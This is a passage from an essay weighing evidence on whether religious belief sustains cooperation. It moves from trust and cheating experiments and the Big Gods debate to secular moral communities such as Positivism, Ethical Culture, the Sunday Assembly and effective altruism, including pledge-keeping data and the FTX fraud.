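*In their God we trust* (2025) reports three experiments on trust with 1,784 people in the United States, Israel and Fiji. Participants put more trust in people who were thinking about God, including people of other religions, and those people usually were more trustworthy. Locke was therefore probably right that swearing by God makes a believer a little more reliable. But he also thought society would collapse without belief in God, and in the experiments on giving, thinking about God increased giving by only about four cents on the dollar.

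The result about police and juries is as doubtful as the one about God. It came from 25 people who did the same kind of task, so it is weak evidence that reminders of courts make people generous.

### A die and two cups

Most of these experiments took place in rich countries. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, studied 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Buddhists in Siberia and Hindus in Mauritius. One of their two games gave people a chance to cheat without any risk of getting caught:

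1. The player sits alone with 30 coins, a two-coloured die and two cups. One cup is his own, and the other belongs to a stranger in a distant village who shares his religion.
2. Before each roll, he chooses a cup in his head.
3. If the die shows one colour, he must put a coin in the cup he chose. If it shows the other colour, the coin must go in the other cup.
4. He repeats this until he has used all the coins.

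An honest player will put about 15 coins in each cup. Nobody else knows which cup he had in mind, so he can favour himself on any roll. But if many players end up with more than half the coins, the researchers can tell that some of them cheated.

People who believed in a more watchful and punishing god cheated less. The odds of a coin going to the distant stranger were 26 per cent higher among people who gave their god the highest rating for these traits than among those who gave the lowest. That difference would raise a player's allocation to the stranger from 14 coins to nearly 16. In a dictator game with ten coins, people who gave the highest rating allocated up to 1.25 more coins to the stranger than those who gave the lowest. Belief in a god who rewarded good behaviour made no clear difference, nor did opinions of the local police.

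The benefit was clearest for strangers who shared the player's religion. For people of another religion, belief in a watchful god made no reliable difference in the die game, and it made a difference in the dictator game only after the researchers adjusted for how close players felt to the other group. Pasek and colleagues found more generosity toward people of other religions, and think the earlier results were unclear partly because the other groups varied so much between places.

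Lang and colleagues adjusted for age, family size, poverty and many other factors, but people who believe in strict gods may still differ from their neighbours in ways nobody measured. To get around this problem, the team also ran an experiment in which some people played in a temple or beside religious objects. These players gave no more to distant fellow believers than players who had no religious reminder. The researchers think this is because most people were already sharing about equally, so the reminders could not increase sharing much.

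*Gods are watching and so what* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same project to test whether it matters what a god cares about. Participants listed the things that anger their god, and those who listed more immoral behaviour did not reliably share more fairly. People may respond more to a god's watching than to his morals, or such lists may be a poor guide to what they believe. Either way, it's hard to credit the fairness to religious teaching about right and wrong.

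### Did watching gods build cities?

Ara Norenzayan argued in *Big Gods* (2013) that belief in watchful gods helped people live in large societies. Everyone in a village knows who cheats, but a cheat in a city can move on to someone who has never heard of him. Norenzayan thought that people who believed in a god who punishes cheating could trust fellow believers they had never met, and that their groups therefore grew, traded more and won more wars, spreading their religions as they did. If this is right, belief in watchful gods should appear in the historical record before very large societies, or at least while those societies were growing.

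Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues concluded in *Nature* in 2019 that moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging each other, appeared only after a society had grown to about a million people. They used Seshat, a database with records of 414 societies over 10,000 years.

*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 490 of the 801 entries on such gods, or 61 per cent, were blank. Whitehouse's team had counted every blank as evidence that people had no such god. Most of the blanks came from smaller societies, many of which had no writing. In Hawaii, for example, the database first records moralizing gods when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although Hawaiians had probably believed in punishing spirits long before. When Beheim and colleagues left out the blanks, the result reversed, and moralizing gods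 came first.

Whitehouse's team retracted the paper, as Retraction Watch (2021) reported. They have since published a corrected and expanded analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintain that their main findings stand. Norenzayan was one of Beheim's co-authors, so each side was defending its own theory. Beheim's team also got a less decisive result when they excluded regions where conquerors or missionaries had introduced the gods. In the remaining six regions, belief in the gods clearly came first only if the researchers assumed that it had existed for 300 years before anyone recorded it. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows which came first.

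Even if gods did come first, people might not need them now. Norenzayan himself thinks that some societies, including those in Scandinavia, used religion to build cooperation and then kept cooperating after they gave it up.

In *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose that people favour belief in divine punishment because they think *other* people need it. On this account, the belief can spread whether or not it makes anyone more honest, and it loses its appeal once people feel they can rely on each other without it. Locke fits this theory because he worried about whether other people would keep their oaths.

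### Praying together

Religious people usually belong to a group as well as believing in a god, and the group may matter more for cooperation. Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, most from the nineteenth century. After 20 years, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

Sosis and Eric Bressler later studied 83 communes in more detail and counted the sacrifices each one required, such as giving up meat, alcohol or private property. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, probably because free riders stayed away. Secular communes that required more sacrifices did not last longer. Sosis suggested that people accept a sacrifice more readily when they think it is sacred, whereas members of a secular commune can ask why meat is banned and decide that the reason isn't good enough. This should worry consequentialists,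 because they want people to ask what rules are for.

The comparison still isn't a fair test of the effect of belief. Several of the longest-lasting religious communes, such as the Harmonists and Amana, started as German congregations whose members emigrated together. They shared a language and had known each other for years, advantages that secular communes of strangers lacked.

Shariff and Norenzayan cite a study in which Sosis and Bradley Ruffle compared religious and secular kibbutzim, Israeli communities whose members share their property. They gave pairs of members from the same kibbutz a common pot of money, and both members earned more if each took less. Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, and the men who prayed together every day took least. Religious women, who had no duty to attend communal prayers, took more than the men. Since the women believed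 in the same God, praying together probably explains more of the result than belief does.

Robert Putnam and David Campbell reached a similar conclusion about Americans in *American Grace* (2010). Churchgoers gave and volunteered more than other people, to secular causes as well as religious ones, but their beliefs about God or the afterlife made little difference once the researchers accounted for how many friends they had at church. This suggests that an atheist who attends with his wife and joins in the church suppers would volunteer more than a devout believer who prays alone.

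Timing seems to matter too. Deepak Malhotra found that religious people in an online auction were more likely than others to respond to a charitable appeal on Sundays but not on other days, although their belief in God presumably didn't change during the week.

### Denmark and Louisiana

The sociologist Phil Zuckerman thinks comparisons between countries show that people don't need God to behave well. In passages quoted in *Atheist Morality Without God*, he writes that the least religious countries have less murder, corruption and poverty than the most religious ones, as well as longer life expectancy. He finds the same pattern within the United States, where Louisiana and Mississippi are more religious than Vermont and Massachusetts and have more violent crime. He also notes that medieval England, where nearly everyone was devout, had about ten times the murder rate of twentieth-century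 England.

Denmark shows that a society need not collapse when its members stop believing in God. But Zuckerman's comparisons can't show that losing religion makes a country safer, or even that it does no harm.

Denmark is also rich, with honest courts and generous pensions, so it would probably be a pleasant country whatever Danes believed about God. The essay that quotes Zuckerman also lists Russia among the countries with many unbelievers, and Russia has had far more murders per person than most of Europe. In England, most of the fall in murder happened before 1800, when almost nobody was openly atheist. Most Danes still belong to the national Lutheran church, so Denmark is better evidence about life without much belief than about life without any religious institution.

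Safety may also make people less religious. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan who had suffered more in civil wars were more likely to take part in religious groups years later. After the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, people in the affected area became more likely to turn to religion, although the rest of New Zealand was becoming less religious. If danger makes people religious, dangerous countries will be more religious even if religion has no effect on crime.

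Comparisons between countries can also mislead us about individuals. In the invented example below, believers commit slightly fewer crimes than unbelievers in both countries, yet the more religious country has far more crime.

| | Believers | Crimes per 1,000 believers | Crimes per 1,000 unbelievers | Crimes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 90% | 50 | 60 | 51 |
| Rich country | 30% | 10 | 12 | 11.4 |

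Poverty could explain why the more religious country has more crime (last column), and something else, such as age, could explain why religious people have a slightly lower crime rate within each country (middle columns). The table therefore doesn't show whether religion causes or prevents crime.

### Shops, lotteries and lessons

To separate the effect of religion from that of everything that comes with it, researchers need cases where something outside people's control changes how religious they are. One such case is the repeal of laws that made shops close on Sundays. Many American states repealed these laws at different times, and churches then had to compete with shops.

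Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found that after states repealed laws restricting Sunday trading, people went to church less and gave less to churches, but their giving to other organizations did not fall comparably. People who had been churchgoers also drank more and used more drugs. In a later study with Alan Gerber, they estimated that repeal cut church attendance by 5 per cent and election turnout by about one percentage point. Voting is a cooperative norm, since each person could stay at home and leave it to everyone else. But repeal also changed when people worked and shopped, which may have kept some of them from voting. Both studies also concern church attendance, and people who stop attending may believe in God as firmly as before.

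In Pakistan, a lottery decides which applicants can join a government-run pilgrimage to Mecca. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer compared winners and losers of the 2006 lottery several months after the pilgrimage. Because the winners were chosen at random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. Afterward, the winners were more observant, had a better opinion of other ethnic groups and other branches of Islam, and were more likely to say that people of different religions could live in harmony. This is some of the best evidence that a religious experience can make people more sympathetic to other groups, although the researchers measured what people said, not how they treated anyone. Pilgrims also spend weeks among Muslims from all over the world, and this contact may have changed their attitudes more than the prayers did.

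The nearest thing to an experiment on religious teaching took place in the Philippines. Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan worked with a Protestant charity that taught several thousand very poor families about health and earning a living. In some randomly chosen communities, it also taught Christian theology and values. Six months later, families given the religious lessons were more religious and earned more than the others, but were no more satisfied with their lives. After 30 months, they were no longer more intensely religious. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether religion reduces poverty, so the results provide little evidence about whether the families became more honest with their neighbours.

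These designs are much better than comparing Denmark with Louisiana. But none of the researchers made people stop believing that God was watching and then checked whether they repaid their debts, and it is hard to think of an ethical way to do that.

### Police, neighbours and pensions

Experiments provide good evidence that people can make each other cooperate without a god. In 2000 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published experiments in which each of four players got 20 tokens and could put some into a shared fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 to each player, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Without punishment, people contributed less and less, and by the last round most contributed nothing. When players could pay to fine each other after each round, contributions rose, approaching the full 20 tokens in groups that stayed together.

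This did not work everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter later ran a similar game in 16 cities. In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly fined people who gave too little. In Athens and Muscat, many also fined people who gave a lot, and cooperation stayed low. Fining generous players was more common in countries where people had less confidence in the law. So human punishment can replace divine punishment, but only if people direct it at those who give too little.

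Believers seem to accept the police as a partial substitute for religion. In *Reminders of Secular Authority Reduce Believers' Distrust of Atheists*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) found that believers distrusted atheists less after watching a video about effective policing.

That still leaves dishonest acts that nobody will ever discover. Alain Cohn and colleagues tested something close to this by handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries, where an employee who kept one ran very little risk. On average, 40 per cent of employees contacted the owner of a wallet with no money in it, and 51 per cent did when it held about $13. The Scandinavian countries and Switzerland had some of the highest rates, so a habit of honesty can evidently survive among people who are not very religious. China, which also has few believers, had one of the lowest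 rates, though researchers who repeated the test there found that many people had kept the wallet safe without emailing anyone.

Governments can also take over some of what congregations do for their members. In America during the Depression, churches ran soup kitchens and helped the unemployed. Gruber and Hungerman estimated that churches' charitable spending fell by about 30 per cent in response to the New Deal, which spent far more on relief than the churches ever had. A pension replaces the money a congregation might have given a widow, and is more reliable, but it doesn't replace visits from other members.

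Courts, reputation and welfare states seem able to replace most of what belief in a watching god does for cooperation, at least in countries rich and honest enough to run them well. Thinking about God may make believers in these experiments more cooperative, but only slightly. The friendships and habits that come with a congregation seem harder to replace.

None of this is evidence for or against consequentialism, because researchers have compared more religious people with less religious people, and hardly any of the less religious people were consequentialists. The hotel clerk in Copenhagen who emailed a stranger about his wallet had probably never asked which rules have the best results. He may have been following morals that his family learned from Lutheranism.

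## What happened when groups tried to live by a secular ethic?

The Danes may have inherited their honesty from a church most of them no longer believe in. A few groups have instead chosen a morality without God and then organised people around it. Most of the secular communes that Sosis counted failed within 20 years. Groups whose members kept their own homes and jobs have often lasted longer, but few of them were consequentialist.

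### Comte's calendar

The French philosopher Auguste Comte thought that science had discredited belief in God but that people still needed something to worship. In the 1850s he proposed a religion that worshipped Humanity, by which he meant everyone, past, present and future, who contributes to human life. Its motto was "Live for others", and Comte coined the word "altruism" to go with it. T. H. Huxley called the religion "Catholicism minus Christianity". Comte planned a priesthood, long daily prayers and nine sacraments, the last of which came seven years after death, when priests would decide whether the dead person deserved to join Humanity. His calendar had thirteen months, named after people such as Moses, Aristotle and Shakespeare.

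Comte judged conduct by how well it served Humanity, which is close to consequentialism. But he had no interest in adding up individuals' well-being, and he wanted experts to tell everyone else what served Humanity.

Mill had admired Comte's early work and helped to raise money for him. In *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865) he agreed that a religion could do without God, and that the human race was worthy of devotion. He disliked almost everything Comte built on this. Comte thought people should train themselves out of every pleasure that did not keep them fit to serve others. Mill answered that everyone owes a certain level of unselfishness, and that going beyond it deserves praise but is not a duty. In his autobiography he described Comte's plan for society as the most complete despotism ever devised, except perhaps for Ignatius Loyola's.

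Richard Congreve, a former Oxford tutor, preached the first English sermon of the new religion in 1859 and founded the London Positivist Society in 1867. He fell out with his closest followers in 1878 and started a separate Church of Humanity. The English believers probably never numbered more than a few hundred, and their congregations died out during the twentieth century. The novelist Alice Thomas Ellis grew up in the Church of Humanity and converted to Catholicism. Comte's ideas had more success in Brazil, where his admirers helped found the republic in 1889 and put his words "Order and Progress" on the flag. A few chapels survive there.

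### Sundays without God

Felix Adler, a rabbi's son, founded the New York Society for Ethical Culture in 1876. Members met on Sundays for music and a talk about how to live, and could believe what they liked about God. They opened a free kindergarten and sent nurses to the homes of the poor. In 1886 Adler's assistant Stanton Coit set up one of America's first settlement houses, where educated volunteers lived in a slum and worked with their neighbours.

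The movement has lasted for well over a century but is very small, with about 30 congregations and fewer than 10,000 members in 2014. The British branch did worse. Its supporters started 74 ethical societies between 1886 and 1927, but only ten remained in 1934. Only one is left today, at Conway Hall in London, and it began in 1787 as a Christian congregation.

Ethical Culture was secular but not consequentialist. Adler took from Kant the idea that each person has a worth that other people's benefits cannot outweigh, so he would have sided with Anscombe about the innocent man and the mob.

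The Sunday Assembly has a slogan, "Live better, help often, wonder more", but no moral theory. Two comedians, Sanderson Jones and Pippa Evans, started it in January 2013 because they wanted "something like church but without God". More than 300 people came to the first meeting, in a former church in north London, to sing pop songs, hear a talk and drink tea. By December 2019 there were assemblies in 48 places, but Faith Hill reported in *The Atlantic* that year that monthly attendance had fallen from about 5,000 in 2016 to about 3,500 in 2018. Volunteers ran most assemblies and got tired, and a new assembly has no endowment or building.

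Michael Price and Jacques Launay followed 92 Sunday Assembly members for six months and reported in 2018 that well-being improved among those who joined in informal activities, such as shared meals and small groups. The sample was small and had no comparison group, and people who were already starting to feel better may have joined in more. In 2021 Sarah Charles and colleagues questioned people before and after Sunday Assembly meetings and church services. Both groups felt closer to the people around them afterwards, by similar amounts, so singing and sitting together seem to bring people closer even without God, at least for a short time. Neither study tested whether members treated other people better.

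### A tithe for strangers

Effective altruism is the closest thing there has been to a community of consequentialists. It grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in 2009, inspired partly by Singer's argument that letting a distant child die is like walking past one drowning in a pond. Its leaders say that people don't have to be utilitarians to join, since anyone may want their charity to do as much good as possible, but most members lean that way. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 81 per cent of respondents chose consequentialism, mostly of the utilitarian sort, from a list of four moral views that the survey did not define. By comparison, about three in ten academic philosophers favour consequentialism.

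Members are also mostly secular. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, report that 80 per cent of 3,567 respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. This is the latest figure, because the 2024 survey left the question out. Christians in the movement can take its advice on where to give and keep their own reasons for giving. They have their own organisation, EACH, which surveyed 400 practising British and American Christians about charity as research for a book (*Results of a survey of 400 Christians*).

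The movement's best-known practice resembles church tithing. Pledgers promise publicly to give at least a tenth of their income, until they retire, to the organisations they believe will do the most good with it. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* counts 11,153 pledgers in 118 countries. Another 22 people have promised to give away everything above an allowance they set themselves. The *August News* (2025) newsletter reports that pledgers donated more than $50 million in 2024.

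Like a tithe, the pledge leaves people free to enjoy the other nine-tenths of their income. Act consequentialists would have trouble justifying a line at 10 per cent, since the next dollar would usually also do more good in Malawi than if the donor kept it. Mill could justify it as the level everybody owes. The pledge differs from a tithe in who gets the money and who checks that it was given. A tithe has traditionally supported priests and the local poor. Mormons, who still tithe, see their bishop every year to declare whether they paid in full. Pledgers can choose whether to record their gifts on a website.

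Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, looked at how many do. The share who record a gift *t* years after pledging fits the formula

27.8 + (59.4 − 27.8) × 0.52*ᵗ* per cent

which gives these figures:

| Years since pledging | Share recording a gift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |

Pledgers who record no gifts may still be giving, so the organisation wrote to those with none recorded in 2023. About a tenth answered, and of those 48 people, 28 said they had given. Staff then followed up with 50 of the people who had not replied. Six of them said how much they had given to highly effective charities, and all six said zero. If the rest of the pledgers who had not replied were like those six, only about 5 per cent of non-recorders gave. Since 35 per cent of pledgers recorded a gift and 65 per cent did not, the total who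 gave would be about 38 per cent, which Whitfield rounds to 40.

Six replies are very little evidence, and two more people said they had donated but couldn't say how much. Most of those who replied said they meant to give later or had no income that year. Still, most pledgers appear not to keep the pledge in a typical year, and Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* finds that people drop out faster than the organisation had thought. Those who stay give more over time. Giving What We Can expects the average new pledger to give about $100,000 over a lifetime, though Whitfield estimates that only a third of pledgers' donations happen because of the organisation.

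This is a poor record for keeping a promise, but a rather good one compared with tithing. Surveys of American Christians usually find that only a small minority give a tenth of their income, even though they have heard sermons about it since childhood. Both groups would be poor credit risks, but lenders pursue borrowers who stop paying, whereas the strangers let down by a lapsed pledger never heard of the promise.

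The donations that do arrive accomplish a lot. GiveWell (2026), whose donors include many people outside effective altruism, estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 reporting year will save 86,000 lives. The movement is also prominent enough to be attacked, as Ethical Culture rarely was. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a first-person post on Singer's newsletter, defends it against the Trump administration, which has attacked it mainly over its members' warnings about artificial intelligence.

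### The utilitarian who stole

Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most famous donor, called himself a utilitarian from his university days, when MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. In 2019 Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by 2022 his foundation was handing out more than $100 million to causes the movement favoured.

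In November 2022 FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money, and about $8 billion of it was missing. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend it. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

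The best evidence against the theory comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been Sam Bankman-Fried's girlfriend. She testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarianism. He was also open about his taste for risk. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him in early 2022 about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, he was willing to take it, with some caveats, and to keep taking it. Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left by then is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840.

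Someone who reasons this way about the world could easily reason the same way about other people's savings. MacAskill and others replied that he had misused the theory. They had warned in print against breaking ordinary moral rules for the greater good, because such calculations nearly always go wrong. The fraud was a disaster by consequentialism's own standard, since customers lost access to their savings, charities lost grants they were counting on, and the movement lost much of its good reputation.

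That reply is correct about the fraud, but it doesn't fully clear the theory. Nobody disputes that the results were bad, but critics argue that a clever young man who took act consequentialism seriously, and rejected the firm rules that Hare and Chappell would add, could find no other reason in it to leave the money alone. Consequentialists who want their theory to replace religious morality have to consider how overconfident people will apply it, since it will reach many of them.

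The theory may also have had little to do with it. A few days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in a private exchange whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he more or less agreed. He later said she had misunderstood him. If his first answer was true, he was an ordinary swindler who used moral language to appear respectable, as others have used the Bible.

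The aftermath of the bankruptcy is awkward for anyone who judges acts by their actual results. The people who took over the company recovered enough to offer most customers more than their accounts had been worth on the day it failed, mainly because its investments had risen in value. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that he could have repaid everyone. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, the judges held that this did not matter, given the evidence of fraud. Most consequentialists would agree, because they judge a gamble by its odds rather than its result.

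One fraud can't show that consequentialists are less honest than believers. The Baptist Foundation of Arizona, which sold investments to churchgoers and promised to spend the profits on good works, collapsed in 1999 owing some 11,000 people more than $500 million. In 2004, researchers at John Jay College found that 4,392 American priests, about 4 per cent of those who served between 1950 and 2002, had been accused of sexually abusing minors. Catholic teaching forbids such abuse without exception, but many bishops quietly moved the accused men to new parishes to spare the Church a scandal. Anscombe's absolute rules were supposed to prevent that sort of calculation.

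### Lunch after the seminar

Consequentialists mostly spread their ethic by argument, and philosophers have started to test whether argument changes what people do. In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published the best experiment on this question. They randomly assigned the discussion groups of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university to one of two topics. Half the students read and discussed an argument against eating meat, and some also watched a video. The other half did the same with an article on giving to charity.

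Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical. The researchers then checked nearly 14,000 campus dining card receipts from 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second.

Seven percentage points is a lot for one article and a fifty-minute discussion. The receipts covered only one term, though. The students also discussed the article with classmates and a teaching assistant, so some may have ordered the salad because their friends did.

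Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman also held a contest to find the argument that would persuade people to donate the most to charity from a $10 bonus they had a chance of winning. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Singer, raised the average donation from about $2.60 to about $4. It pointed out that a small sum can save a child from going blind, so it relied partly on sympathy for a child as well as on argument.

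If studying some ethics makes people behave slightly better, those who study it for decades should behave much better. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a study published in 2014, which surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects at universities in five American states.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say regularly eating mammals' meat is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
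| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The ethicists held far stricter opinions than other professors, but what they ate for dinner didn't reliably differ. They were also no more likely to vote, answer students' emails or keep in touch with their mothers. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that academic ethics books were more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

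He suspects that most people, including ethicists, aim to be about as good as the people around them, not good by an absolute standard. This would explain why the students changed a little when a whole class took up the question together, while a professor who reads about famine alone in an office does not change. If he is right, a moral theory won't have much effect on people unless others around them take it up too.

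### What the neighbours are for

A church provides that company every week, and effective altruists have copied some of it. They hold conferences and local meetings, and pledgers put a small orange diamond beside their names online so that others will see it. Some effective altruists also attend the Secular Solstice, a winter evening of songs, stories and candles that Raymond Arnold started in New York in 2011 with 20 friends and that is now held in several countries. Rituals like this don't require a belief in God, and a consequentialist has no reason to object to them if they help.

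Forgiveness is harder for secular groups to copy. A Catholic who has stopped giving, or done something much worse, can confess, do penance and start again, whereas a pledger who has given nothing for three years gets a survey by email. Pledgers with no recorded gifts answered one such survey about a quarter as often as the others did, and Whitfield guesses that people dislike admitting they haven't kept their word. A consequentialist has good reason to welcome them back, since guilt about not giving last year does good only if it leads them to give this year, but someone has to tell them they are welcome, preferably in person.

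Consequentialism is in tension with the way members of a group help each other in a crisis. When a member of a congregation falls ill, the others bring food and drive the children to school without asking whether they could do more good elsewhere, which an impartial utilitarian should ask. Two-level consequentialists can answer that groups whose members look after each other last longer and so do more good in the end. That is plausible, although a sick person might prefer a visitor who would come without needing that justification.

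No community has yet raised a generation on openly consequentialist grounds to have the kind of conscience that Mill and Hare wanted to give children. None of the newer groups has had much chance to bring up children. Ethical Culture societies run Sunday schools, and the St Louis society opened its school in 1887, but effective altruists mostly join as adults. In the 2022 survey, people first got involved at an average age of 26, which is late to acquire such a conscience.
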